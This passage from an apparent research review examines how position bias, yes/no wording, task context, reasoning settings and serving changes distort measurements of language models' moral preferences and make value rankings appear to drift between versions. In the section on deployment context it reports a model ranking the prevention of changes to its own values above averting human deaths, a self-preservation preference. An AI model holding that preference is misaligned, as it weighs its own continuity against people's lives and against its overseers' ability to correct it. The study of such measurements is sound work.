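The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because a retest needs two answers to match and full agreement needs five. If every answer were equally repeatable, the retest rates would imply full agreement in roughly 80 to 97 per cent of groups. That is still well above what Lee found, so Lee's conclusion stands. The low figures also make the models look less consistent than they are. A model that gave its usual answer nine times in ten would give that answer for all five stories only 59 per cent of the time. Lee also cites the fact that at least three of the five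 choices agreed in every group as evidence of stable majority preferences, but this is always true with two options and five choices.

Agreement was nearly full for hedonism against universalism and lowest for security against universalism. Seven of the eight models ranked security and universalism in the top two places, and six ranked hedonism last. The pattern therefore looks like the near-tie effect also seen with position bias, with the story deciding the choice where the margin is small. Lee instead attributes the low agreement to security and universalism being neighbours in Schwartz's theory, which arranges the values in a circle by how compatible their motives are. However, benevolence, conformity and tradition lie between them on that circle.

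Each model wrote new dilemmas, so the five stories differed in their facts as well as their wording. Some of the changes in choice may have been reasonable responses to those different facts, so the figures are an upper limit on the effect of framing alone. Position bias may also have contributed to the changes if the A/B order varied within a group of five.

Rewording the question alone can also change a model's ratings. Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* varied the wording of moral questions, asking how acceptable or how right a course of action was, or whether one "should" take it. For the typical configuration, differences between forms of the question accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance across forms, and chance variation between repeats for the other 10. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" was the largest source of the variation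 between forms, at 45 per cent, while the length of the scale contributed only 2 or 3 per cent. The three words differ slightly in meaning, since an act can be acceptable without being something one should do. Asking one form many times would have averaged away only the variation due to chance.

### Reversing the question

A yes/no question is a forced choice between two verdicts on one course of action. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, reversed such questions. According to Huang, when they asked a model whether it approved of a course of action and separately whether it opposed it, the model said yes to both or no to both far too often, and it was much more sensitive to the reversal than people were. They call this the yes-no bias. Huang found it again in newer models with question pairs based on theirs.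 For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of answering "no" to both questions exceeded the rate of answering "yes" to both by 0.83 to 0.86, depending on how Huang worded the reversed question. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was 0.48 to 0.58.

A model that answers "no" to both a question and its reverse may favor the word "no", whichever answer comes second in "yes or no", or negative verdicts. An ordinary yes/no question can't separate these causes, because "no" is both the second option and the negative verdict.

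To separate them, Huang used 20 moral dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Their subjects include sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing wealth and assisted dying. In each, one option breaks a moral rule or does harm for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered in 23 configurations, in 1,353,104 separate conversations. Some providers' models refused the two dilemmas about a veterinarian, so the main results use the other 18. The large number of calls makes the estimates precise for those dilemmas, but 18 dilemmas can't represent all moral questions.

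The first design crosses the direction of the question with the printed order of the answers. The table below shows invented results. An answer counts as an endorsement if it favours the greater-good course, which means "yes" to the "approve" question or "no" to the "oppose" question.

| Printed order | Endorses when asked "approve" | Endorses when asked "oppose" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | 30% | 90% | −60 points |
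| "no or yes" | 45% | 65% | −20 points |

A model that treats approving and opposing as opposites has a gap of zero in both rows, whatever its view of the course. This model has a pull towards "no" in both rows, and the pull is stronger when "no" comes second. Half the sum of the gaps, −40 points, is the word part, which remains when the order changes. Half the difference, −20 points, is the position part, which reverses with the order. Written with $d_{yn}$ for the gap when "yes" comes first and $d_{ny}$ for the gap when "no" comes first, the split is

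$$d_{yn} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yn} - d_{ny})}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yn} + d_{ny})}_{\text{word}} .$$

Huang calls $d_{yn}$ the apparent bias because it is what a researcher sees after reversing the question but keeping "yes or no" in its usual order.

The word part still mixes a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for the affirmative verdict. The second design therefore uses neutral labels. For example, it asks "Do you approve" of a course and tells the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. This crossed design also yielded the label and position pulls of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Across the eight forms of each question, the affirmative verdict has each letter and each slot equally often, so any remaining preference for it is verdict attachment. The table gives the main results for three models without reasoning, on a scale from −1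 to +1.

| Model | Apparent bias | Position part | Word part | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias of −0.91 means it endorsed the greater-good course 91 percentage points more often when "no" was the endorsing answer than when "yes" was. Most of this gap came from a preference for the word "no", and the rest from a preference for the option listed second. When neutral letters labelled the answers, the model had no detectable preference for either verdict. The exact figures are less certain than the general pattern, because Huang could use only 42.6 per cent of the planned sets of yes/no forms for this model. The other sets each had at least one unreadable answer.

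Answering "no" to both questions can be honest. Someone undecided about a course of action may neither approve of it nor oppose it, and a forced choice gives them no other way to say so. Huang concedes that forced yes/no answers cannot fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency. But neutrality does not explain Sonnet 4.5's results well. A neutral model should keep giving the negative verdict when the answer is "B" instead of "no", and Sonnet 4.5 didn't. Being close to a tie on most dilemmas does not alone explain the results either, since GPT-5.4 mini was near a tie almost as often as Sonnet 4.5 but had almost no bias towards either word.

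GPT-5.6-Luna has the opposite profile. Yes/no questions asked in both directions and both orders would show almost no bias. When the answers were letters, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71 per cent of the time, although half the questions asked whether it approved of a course of action and half whether it opposed the same one. The 95 per cent interval for its verdict attachment ran from +0.27 to +0.58. Huang repeated the test with numerals, plus and minus signs and other labels at three levels of reasoning effort, and Luna preferred the affirmative in all fifteen combinations, by +0.16 to +0.42. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern more mildly, with an apparent bias of +0.07 and a verdict attachment of +0.26.

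Huang's interpretation is that Luna's verdict attachment was there all along and that the yes/no test could not expose it. The word part and verdict attachment are the same quantity measured with different answers: the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones. For Luna it was −0.03 with "yes" and "no" and +0.42 with "A" and "B". If Huang is right, a pull of about 0.45 towards the word "no" must have cancelled the attachment almost exactly in the yes/no questions. Alternatively, the attachment may appear only when the model has to translate its verdict into an arbitrary label. Under either explanation, Luna's balanced yes/no answers had little net bias, and switching from words to letters would have introduced a large one.

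Verdict attachment also depends on how the researcher reverses the question. Changing "approve" to "oppose" replaces one word, but in a supplementary test on the three models in the table, Huang rewrote the whole question in the style of Cheung and colleagues. Each dilemma had two questions about complementary actions, with "yes" favouring the greater good in one and the rule in the other. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, from +0.39 to +0.13 with plus and minus signs, and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numerals. All three new intervals include zero.

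The time between the two rounds is an unlikely explanation. On prompts that were identical in both rounds, Luna's average stance differed by only 0.001, although about one in seven individual answers changed. Huang therefore limits the +0.42 to the version of the test that uses "approve" and "oppose".

Luna was still biased with the rewritten questions. Its word part fell from −0.03 to −0.29, about the same drop as with letters. This suggests that the new questions made Luna less willing to affirm anything, whatever the answer labels, and that the difference between words and letters stayed at about 0.4. Rewriting increased the apparent yes-no bias of the two Claude models, from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5, with both answering "no" to nearly everything. A single number therefore cannot describe a model's yes-no bias, because the result also depends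 on the pair of questions.

Huang estimated 276 components across the 23 configurations, and 139 had intervals that excluded zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Huang claims in the main text that every configuration has at least one such component. Under a stricter test that corrects for the number of comparisons and ignores very small effects, 20 of the 23 do. The exceptions are the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort.

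To estimate a model's stance without its preference for answering "yes" or "no", we can ask the question in both directions and average how often the model endorses the course of action. The preference cancels out because "yes" supports the course in one direction and opposes it in the other. The formula for a preference between answer positions has the same structure, but each bias needs its own reversal. Printing "no or yes" half the time or swapping the option letters does not correct a preference for affirming.

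### The text around the question

Some context changes the decision itself. Lee's models chose security 2.6 to 21.4 percentage points more often under an immediate deadline than over a long horizon. Mimo V2 Flash ranked power seventh of the ten values overall but fourth in dilemmas about defence, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked it last in both. An emergency or a war can be a good reason to weigh values differently, so such differences are not biases.

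Context that doesn't change the two options or their consequences is harder to interpret. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tests the effect of deployment context, the task in which the model makes its choice. The researchers asked five models the same questions with no task and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They named the task in one line before the options and, in another line after them, told the model to reason within that task before choosing. The models could write up to 768 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning. Repeating the experiments with one-word answers gave the same broad patterns.

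The first experiment asked five models to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. It followed up an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who had found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the Global North and gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time when they swapped the two options. Choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of the 300 tests, which compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait. All five models moved towards the Global South in the video script context and towards the Global North when the prompt named no task. Consistent answers under swapped options therefore do not show that a model will answer consistently across contexts.

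The researchers also paraphrased the questions for Llama 3.3 70B to check that the effect was more than ordinary sensitivity to wording. For this model, paraphrasing made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests, compared with 8 of 150 for changes in temperature and 22 of 60 for the change of task. This is good evidence that context matters more than paraphrase, though it comes from one model and covers only the questions about countries.

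The second experiment used 50 outcomes of the kind in *Utility Engineering*, including a death averted in each of seven world regions, sums of money to receive or owe, animals saved, a nuclear war and an attempt to shut the model down. Every model compared all 1,225 pairs, ten times in each order and context. The overall ranking was very stable, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Yet an average of 60.8 per cent of the outcomes per model changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The share ranged from 44 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 30B.

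Changes in rank were most common for animals saved (34 per cent of the comparisons) and human lives (24 per cent), and least common for world events such as nuclear war (7 per cent). For example, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to its own values above averting one death in a given region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts. A researcher who tested only one context would have reached a conclusion about how Sonnet 4.6 weighs itself against people that depended on the context chosen.

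The researchers also compared exchange rates, which are ratios of two outcomes' utilities used to express how much of one thing a model would give up for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.68. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because the largest of five estimates is above the smallest even when only noise separates them, and because ratios depend on where the scale has its zero, here the outcome "no change".

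Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 2.0 and 0.5 relative to "no change", so their exchange rate is 4. If "no change" becomes more attractive by 0.2 and nothing else moves, the utilities become 1.8 and 0.3, and the rate rises to 6. The gap between the outcomes is still 1.5, so a model would choose between them as before. Ratios are especially unstable for outcomes near zero, which probably explains why the rate shifted by a factor of more than 38 for one pair in twenty. When the researchers divided by the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million instead, the average shift was about a factor of two, which is still large for anyone reporting what a model would pay to save a life.

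A model's preferences may change with context, or the model may be guessing what its user would want to see in, for instance, a Reddit post. The researchers don't separate these explanations, and argue that measured values depend on context either way. A model that shapes its choice to suit a Reddit post may simply be doing its task well, so the change isn't necessarily a framing effect in the strict sense. But for tracking, their argument is sound. A ranking applies to one model version in one context, and leaving the context out does not produce an average over contexts. Only the Reddit context differed more from the others than the prompt without a task did.

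### How stable rankings and unstable choices can coexist

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they estimated were highly correlated across different versions of the prompt. They translated the questions into seven languages, changed the capitalization, phrasing and option labels, and put unrelated text in front of the questions. The studies that found fragility measured something different, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

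Even a high rank correlation allows many small movements in a long list. For 50 outcomes, $n(n^2-1)/6$ in Spearman's formula is 20,825, so a correlation of 0.96 means that the squared changes in rank add up to 833, which is equivalent to every outcome moving about four places. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* the average movement was 2.5 places. With 500 outcomes, as in *Utility Engineering*, the same correlation would allow each to move about 41 places. The correlation stays high because the lists run from catastrophes to great benefits, and no rewording makes a model prefer a nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The order is much less stable within a single group of outcomes. For the human-life outcomes, the correlation between Qwen3 30B's two most different contexts was 0.42.

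The studies also differed in how much they changed the prompts. *Utility Engineering* varied the form of the question, and such changes mattered little in the control with paraphrased questions about countries. Putting unrelated text before a question is a weak test of context, since it gives the model nothing to take into account. Giving the model a task, or having it write a new dilemma, changes much more. The results of Lee and of *LLMs Contain Multitudes* therefore show only that the checks in *Utility Engineering* covered too narrow a range of changes to support a general claim about a model's values, not that the checks were wrong.

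Changing the option labels hardly changes the utilities, because pooling both orders largely cancels even a bias towards "B" as strong as Claude Opus 5's. A high correlation across labels therefore shows that pooling works, but the model can still have a strong label bias.

The large yes-no biases matter little for *Utility Engineering*, because its prompt contains no "yes" or "no" and no verdict to agree with. But they affect studies that ask about one course of action at a time. In those studies, the closest equivalent of the label check would be to reverse the question.

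All of this evidence shows the near-tie pattern. The human-life outcomes, which differ only in region and in whether they avert a death or add a year of life, changed places more often than the catastrophes did. Similarly, Lee's stories had the most effect on values that the models ranked close together.

The evidence needed depends on how far apart the compared items are in the ranking. A high correlation across phrasings, calculated over the whole list, is enough to establish whether a model prefers saving lives to receiving money. It is not enough to support a claim that privacy has overtaken care between two model versions, because values ranked next to each other could swap places under a different wording while the overall correlation stays high.

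## Evidence that these biases change between versions

A shift in the fitted utilities is spurious if it comes from a change in bias rather than a change in values. A bias can change when a developer releases a larger or newer model, trains an existing one further, or changes how much it reasons. It can also change when a provider alters how it serves a model without announcing it.

### Model size and release

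Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and found that order effects become rarer in larger models. The larger models also chose with more confidence and answered more consistently across variations of the same comparison. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. The researchers interpret the growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences become more complete with scale, and the rarer cycles as a sign that they become more coherent.

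Part of the growth in confidence may come from a shrinking position bias. If the researchers calculated confidence from choice rates pooled over both orders, as their procedure suggests, then a weaker position bias raises it just as a firmer preference does. For example, under the formula with stance, susceptibility and width, a model with a stance of 0.1, a width of 0.05 and a susceptibility of 0.2 chooses the option it rates higher in 56 per cent of the pooled answers. If its susceptibility falls to zero and its stance and width stay the same, that figure rises to 88 per cent.

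A cleaner comparison of sizes keeps the model family and the task fixed. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) asked two sizes of Google's Gemma-4, 4B and 31B (about 4 and 31 billion parameters), which of two written arguments was better. They used 15,000 pairs that people had already rated, and showed each pair in both orders. When a model picked the same argument both times, it agreed with the human raters 78.5 per cent of the time for 4B and 80.4 per cent for 31B. But reversing the order changed 4B's choice more often. Where the human ratings were close, this happened in 35.1 per cent of pairs for 4B and 16.6 per cent for 31B. Where people clearly preferred one argument, the rates were 22.7 and 2.6 per cent.

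Both models could also choose a tie but seldom did (3.6 per cent of pairs for 4B and 0.4 per cent for 31B). That counts against the idea that models answer by position only because they have no other way to express indifference, at least when judging arguments.

Newer releases are not reliably less biased than older ones. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang measured three successive releases of Claude Sonnet with reasoning off. The first three rows of the table come from yes/no questions, and the rest come from questions with answers labeled "1" and "2".

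| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias, yes/no | −0.91 | −0.27 | +0.07 |
| Word part, yes/no | −0.70 | −0.15 | +0.11 |
| Position part, yes/no | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Verdict attachment, 1/2 | −0.13 | 0.00 | +0.25 |
| Label pull, 1/2 | −0.23 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Position pull, 1/2 | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Average stance, 1/2 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

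Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias towards "no", while Sonnet 5 had a mild bias towards "yes". Sonnet 5 also preferred the affirmative verdict, which neither Sonnet 4.5 nor Sonnet 4.6 did. Position bias weakened with each release in the yes/no questions. With numerals, it disappeared in Sonnet 4.6 and came back stronger in Sonnet 5. A researcher tracking position bias would therefore report steady improvement or a relapse depending on the answer format.

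The crossed design separates the average stance from these biases, and that average hardly moved. It was also steady with letters as labels, at +0.03, +0.04 and +0.02, but with plus and minus signs it went from −0.23 to +0.05 to −0.06. An average over 18 dilemmas can also hide changes that cancel out.

If the stance averaged zero in all three releases, however, a researcher who asked only whether the model approved of the greater-good course, with "yes or no" in the usual order, would record approval of 50 per cent plus half the apparent bias, or about 5 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, 36 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 53 per cent for Sonnet 5. This increase would look like a model family abandoning its moral rules, but the change in bias would explain all of it.

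Other models show no clear trend either. With letter labels and no reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a verdict attachment of only +0.10, far below both GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6-Luna. Huang concludes that the bias profiles don't follow release date or size, so no fixed correction works across models. He mentions one study, by Parikh, that did find a trend across generations, using tag questions (the kind that end in "isn't it?"). Huang's results conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they seem to, because Mazeika's group compared models of very different scales, while Huang tested only recent models from three leading developers. A trend across a wide range of sizes can easily disappear within a narrow one.

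### Further training

Training can change order effects even when its reward has nothing to do with them. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*, and used a logic solver to check that the two duties in each dilemma could not both be fulfilled. They paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, which gave 780 prompts. For each prompt, Gemma-4 4B wrote eight answers arguing from the assigned framework. The same model then compared the answers two at a time, in both orders, and the training rewarded the answers that won. A pair counted as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order.

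Before and after this training, the researchers gave the model 680 ambiguous moral scenarios from the MoralChoice benchmark and reversed the order of the options. The share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent. Two further runs, one with computer-generated dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, came within about a point of that result. The researchers ran each configuration only once, but the similar results make a fluke unlikely.

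It's less clear that the model's position bias weakened. The model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some verdicts would change even if the options stayed in the same order. A model that picks its favourite 92 per cent of the time in either order gives two different verdicts in about 15 per cent of pairs, compared with about 6 per cent if it picks its favourite 97 per cent of the time. Firmer choices could therefore explain the whole drop. The model did become more decisive in other ways, with its share of evasive answers on a set of everyday advice posts falling from 25.5 to 6.2 per cent.

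The trained model got worse at judging arguments. On the 15,000 pairs, its choice changed with the order in 38.5 per cent of cases, up from 29.9 per cent before training, and it declared ties in 8.8 per cent, up from 3.6 per cent. On the 6,433 pairs where the model had a consistent preference both before and after training, it agreed with people about as often as before (82.2 against 82.4 per cent). The same training run made the model more consistent about order on one task and less consistent on another, so a team that measures order bias with one kind of question cannot assume that the bias changed the same way in the rest of its test.

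The model also became more sensitive to framing. It accepted the framing of the person asking for advice in 5.2 per cent of cases before training and 7.5 per cent after. The model scored its own answers, but the rate also rose, by 4.3 points, when the larger Gemma model scored the same answers. Accuracy on questions about the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. A developer that checked only reversed options would have concluded that the model's moral judgments had become more reliable.

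The researchers reduced order effects even more without any training. With four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt, 2.1 per cent of its verdicts changed with the order, and with four random examples 4.3 per cent did. But acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0 per cent with the chosen examples and 81.4 per cent with the random ones. Editing a system prompt can presumably have similar effects, so two versions with identical weights may still have quite different biases.

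### Reasoning settings

Reasoning usually shrinks the largest biases, but it affects only some components. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, apparent bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.74 to −0.42 in Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives Huang's results for two models whose components changed in different ways. The verdict attachment figures come from questions with letter labels.

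| Model and reasoning setting | Apparent bias | Position part | Word part | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | −0.27 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum | −0.18 | −0.02 | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, low | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.02 | +0.22 |

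Maximum reasoning nearly eliminated Sonnet 4.6's bias towards the last option but did not change its bias towards the word "no". In Luna, reasoning cut verdict attachment by almost half but left the apparent bias unchanged, so a test that only reversed the question would have shown no effect.

Luna's stance also changed. With letter labels, its average moved from the rule-following course towards the greater-good course, going from −0.28 without reasoning to −0.14 at the low setting and +0.08 at the high one. It moved the same way with numerals (−0.29 to +0.14) and with plus and minus signs (−0.20 to +0.08). Since the crossed design cancels the biases out of this average, Luna probably judges these dilemmas differently when it reasons. This change in judgment happened alongside a change in bias, and the apparent bias reflected neither.

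More reasoning doesn't always reduce bias. GPT-5.4 mini's apparent bias was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 at the low reasoning setting and +0.11 at the high one.

The name of a setting is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5 per cent of calls, Sonnet 5 on 99.1 per cent and Luna on 60.5 per cent. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven, compared with 656 at maximum. Two research teams could both report "low reasoning" even if the model reasoned in only one of their studies.

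### Changes in serving

Sonnet 4.6's biases changed within seven weeks in the summer of 2026. Huang put the same questions to the model in June and again in August through the same command-line program, which added the same text to each request apart from date and version stamps. Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier. It adds that the systems around the model, such as the software that routes requests and the safety classifiers, may change, and describes the effects as "minor differences".

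The low reasoning setting triggered reasoning on 59 per cent of repeated calls in June and on none in August. With reasoning off each time, a measure of order bias went from −0.176 in June to −0.091 in August, so a change in the amount of reasoning can't explain the smaller bias. A measure of yes-no bias was −0.273 in both months. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about a veterinarian that it had answered before.

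The order measure is based on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its exact size is uncertain, although two larger comparisons found drops of 41 to 48 per cent. Huang could not tell which part of the serving system had changed and found no notice from the provider. A yes/no test repeated in August would have shown no change in the model.

To judge how much change is normal, Huang also sent identical prompts to three models on two occasions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5 per cent of the time after four weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8 per cent of the time after two weeks, and GPT-5.6-Luna did so 85.6 per cent of the time after three to fourteen days. Luna's lower rate looks like ordinary randomness in single answers rather than drift, since answers three days apart agreed no more often (82.5 per cent, from 126 pairs) than answers about fourteen days apart (85.7 per cent).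 Each model's average stance moved by 0.007 or less.

You can't tell much about a model's bias from a high repeat rate, because a biased model can repeat its answers reliably. Sonnet 4.5, for example, reliably answers "no" to almost everything in yes/no form. Repeat rates do show how much single answers vary when nothing else has changed, and Luna's vary so much that comparing individual answers is almost useless.

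The program that sends the questions can also affect a model's apparent bias. By default, Anthropic's command-line program adds a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering to each question. Huang compared answers collected through such programs with answers from direct requests. Haiku 4.5's apparent bias differed by 0.23 between the two, while GPT-5.5's barely differed. The two sets of answers came from different dates, so some of Haiku's difference may be due to time.

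Ordinary chatbot users face the same problem with less information. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic to score 40 actions of recent US presidents and 15 invented reforms, twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The chatbots scored the actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. These ratings aren't subject to a bias towards one of two options, but they show how a change in the test or the service can look like a change of opinion.

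Both runs on a given day listed the items in the same order, and the order changed each day. For the presidential actions, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes this extra difference mostly to the new order, because it appeared in every configuration and one more day of news could hardly have changed the judgment of actions that were months or years old. How far an item moved in the list mattered little, and Vasilyev concludes that the models responded to the changed prompt as a whole and did not prefer early or late items. He concedes that his design can't fully separate the effect of a new order from that of a new day.

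After that first jump, the scores drifted by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more over the next 24 days, except for Mistral. Reshuffling the list once changed the scores about as much as most of a month did. Researchers who ask each question in a separate conversation avoid this problem, but many tests put several questions in one prompt, where reshuffling them each round would look like a change in the model.

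Mistral's chatbot drifted much further. Its scores differed by an average of 0.67 points between consecutive days and about 1.0 between days 25 days apart. Most of that drift came from 27 September, when Mistral moved the account to a new interface. The most visible sign was that "incognito" mode had become "Temporary chat". The average size of the scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and the chatbot's stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Both stayed there for the rest of the month. Because the drift curve averages over many pairs of days, this single step looked like a gradual change in the chatbot's views.

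Vasilyev found two more episodes. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later training cutoff and rated the reforms as less effective. Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. Its share of zero scores rose from 0.3 to 8.0 per cent at one effort setting and from 2.5 to 14.3 per cent at the other, then returned to normal. Its scores moved towards zero for all four administrations, both Democratic and Republican. That looks more like a new habit in using the scale than a new political view, although a different model behind the same name could also hold milder opinions. Overall, Vasilyev found that the judgments were robust, and two different chatbots asked on the same day gave an action opposite signs only about 4 per cent of the time.

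### Published claims of drift

None of the studies by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, Huang, and Vasilyev describes a case in which researchers published a value change and later traced it to a changed bias, which would be the most direct evidence of harm. The closest example is a mistake that Huang avoided. Sonnet 4.6's order bias differed between answers given through the command-line program and answers to direct requests, and the text that the program adds was the obvious explanation. Only by repeating the measurement through the same program did Huang find that most of the difference had arisen over the weeks between measurements.

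Some published claims are open to the same doubt. According to Vasilyev, Nogueira and colleagues put political questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right, often at the time of a new release, and more hedging over the same period. Most studies place these models to the left of centre. If a model that starts there hedges more, its average answer moves toward the middle, which looks like a move to the right even if its opinions haven't changed. This explanation is a conjecture, and the drift may well be real, but the average position on a scale isn't enough to distinguish a change in opinion from an increase in hedging.

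## How a changed bias becomes a changed ranking

Fitting utilities amounts to averaging log-odds over many pairs, so a bias that changes the log-odds also changes the utilities. A short calculation shows by how much.

### From log-odds to utilities

Suppose a researcher compares $N$ values and asks about every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing value $i$ over value $j$ equal the margin $s_i - s_j$. Let $b$ be the amount that the first slot adds to the log-odds of the option printed there (the formula for wording effects called it $c$). With $b = 1$, the first option wins a tie 73 per cent of the time. Let $o_{ij}$ be +1 when the question prints $i$ first and −1 when it prints $j$ first. Leaving sampling noise aside, the observed log-odds are

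$$y_{ij} = s_i - s_j + b\,o_{ij} .$$

A researcher who ignores the slot looks for utilities $u_i$, summing to zero, whose differences come as close as possible to these log-odds. If "close" means the smallest sum of squared errors, the solution is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \neq i} y_{ij} ,$$

which is the total of value $i$'s log-odds against all the other values, divided by $N$. The margins in that total add up to $N s_i$, because the true utilities also sum to zero. The slot terms add up to $b$ times the number of pairs that print $i$ first ($F_i$) minus the number that print it second ($L_i$). So

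$$u_i = s_i + b\,e_i , \qquad e_i = \frac{F_i - L_i}{N} .$$

The number $e_i$ measures how unevenly the design placed value $i$. For two versions tested with the same design, subtracting one fit from the other gives

$$\Delta u_i = \Delta s_i + \Delta b \cdot e_i ,$$

where $\Delta$ means the newer version's number minus the older one's. The fitted change equals the true change plus a spurious shift. If the bias is the same in both versions, $\Delta b$ is zero and the shift disappears, however large the bias and however lopsided the design. If the design is balanced, every $e_i$ is zero and a change in bias causes no shift.

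A constant bias cancels only if the design stays the same. If a team re-sorts its list between rounds, it changes every $e_i$, and the fitted utilities move even though neither the values nor the bias changed. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "parameter invariance" for the property that an estimate does not depend on which judges and prompts a study used. This fit lacks that property because its estimates depend on which value the study printed first.

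The identity is exact when each pair appears in only one order. When a study pools answers from both orders in unequal numbers, the identity holds to first order, meaning that the error is small if the bias is small. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) proves a more general first-order result for language models that judge other models' answers. In that result, the shift in the fitted parameters is $H^{-1}B\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ contains the biases left out of the fit, $B$ measures how closely each bias lines up with each parameter across the comparisons, and $H$ measures how much the comparisons reveal about the parameters. Both matrices weight a comparison by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the choice rate, so uneven placement distorts the fit most in near-ties, where $p(1-p)$ is largest.

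Liu and colleagues also show that the first-order shift from position vanishes if every pair appears equally often in both orders. They warn that showing each value equally often in each slot doesn't guarantee this. Suppose privacy and care have the same utility and creativity lies 3 below both. One set of questions prints privacy before care, another care before creativity, and another creativity before privacy, so each value comes first once and second once. With $b = 1$, privacy beats care 73 per cent of the time. Privacy beats creativity 88 per cent of the time and care does so 98 per cent of the time, but care's 10-point advantage doesn't make up for its loss to privacy. A maximum-likelihood fit, the usual method, puts privacy about 0.66 above care although they are equal.

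### A ranking reversed by bias alone

The simplest way to write a program that asks about every pair is to go down the list and compare each value with the ones below it. Unless the programmer adds a swap, the value higher on the list always comes first. The $i$-th listed value then comes first in $N - i$ pairs and second in $i - 1$, so its utility shifts by

$$b\,\frac{N+1-2i}{N} .$$

In this invented example, a team tests five values in that way. The older version of the model has no position bias and the newer one has $b = 1$. The true utilities are the same in both.

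| Place on the list | True utility | Placement $e_i$ | Fitted, older version ($b = 0$) | Fitted, newer version ($b = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The last-listed value ranks top in the older version and bottom in the newer one. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is −1, even though none of the underlying values changed. Collecting more answers would only make the wrong result more precise. A maximum-likelihood fit gives the same ten numbers as least squares here.

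The ranking reverses because the value printed first loses all ten pairs in the older version, with 31 to 45 per cent of the answers, and wins all ten in the newer one, with 55 to 69 per cent. None of these rates is extreme, so a researcher who didn't know the order in which the values were printed would take them for mild preferences.

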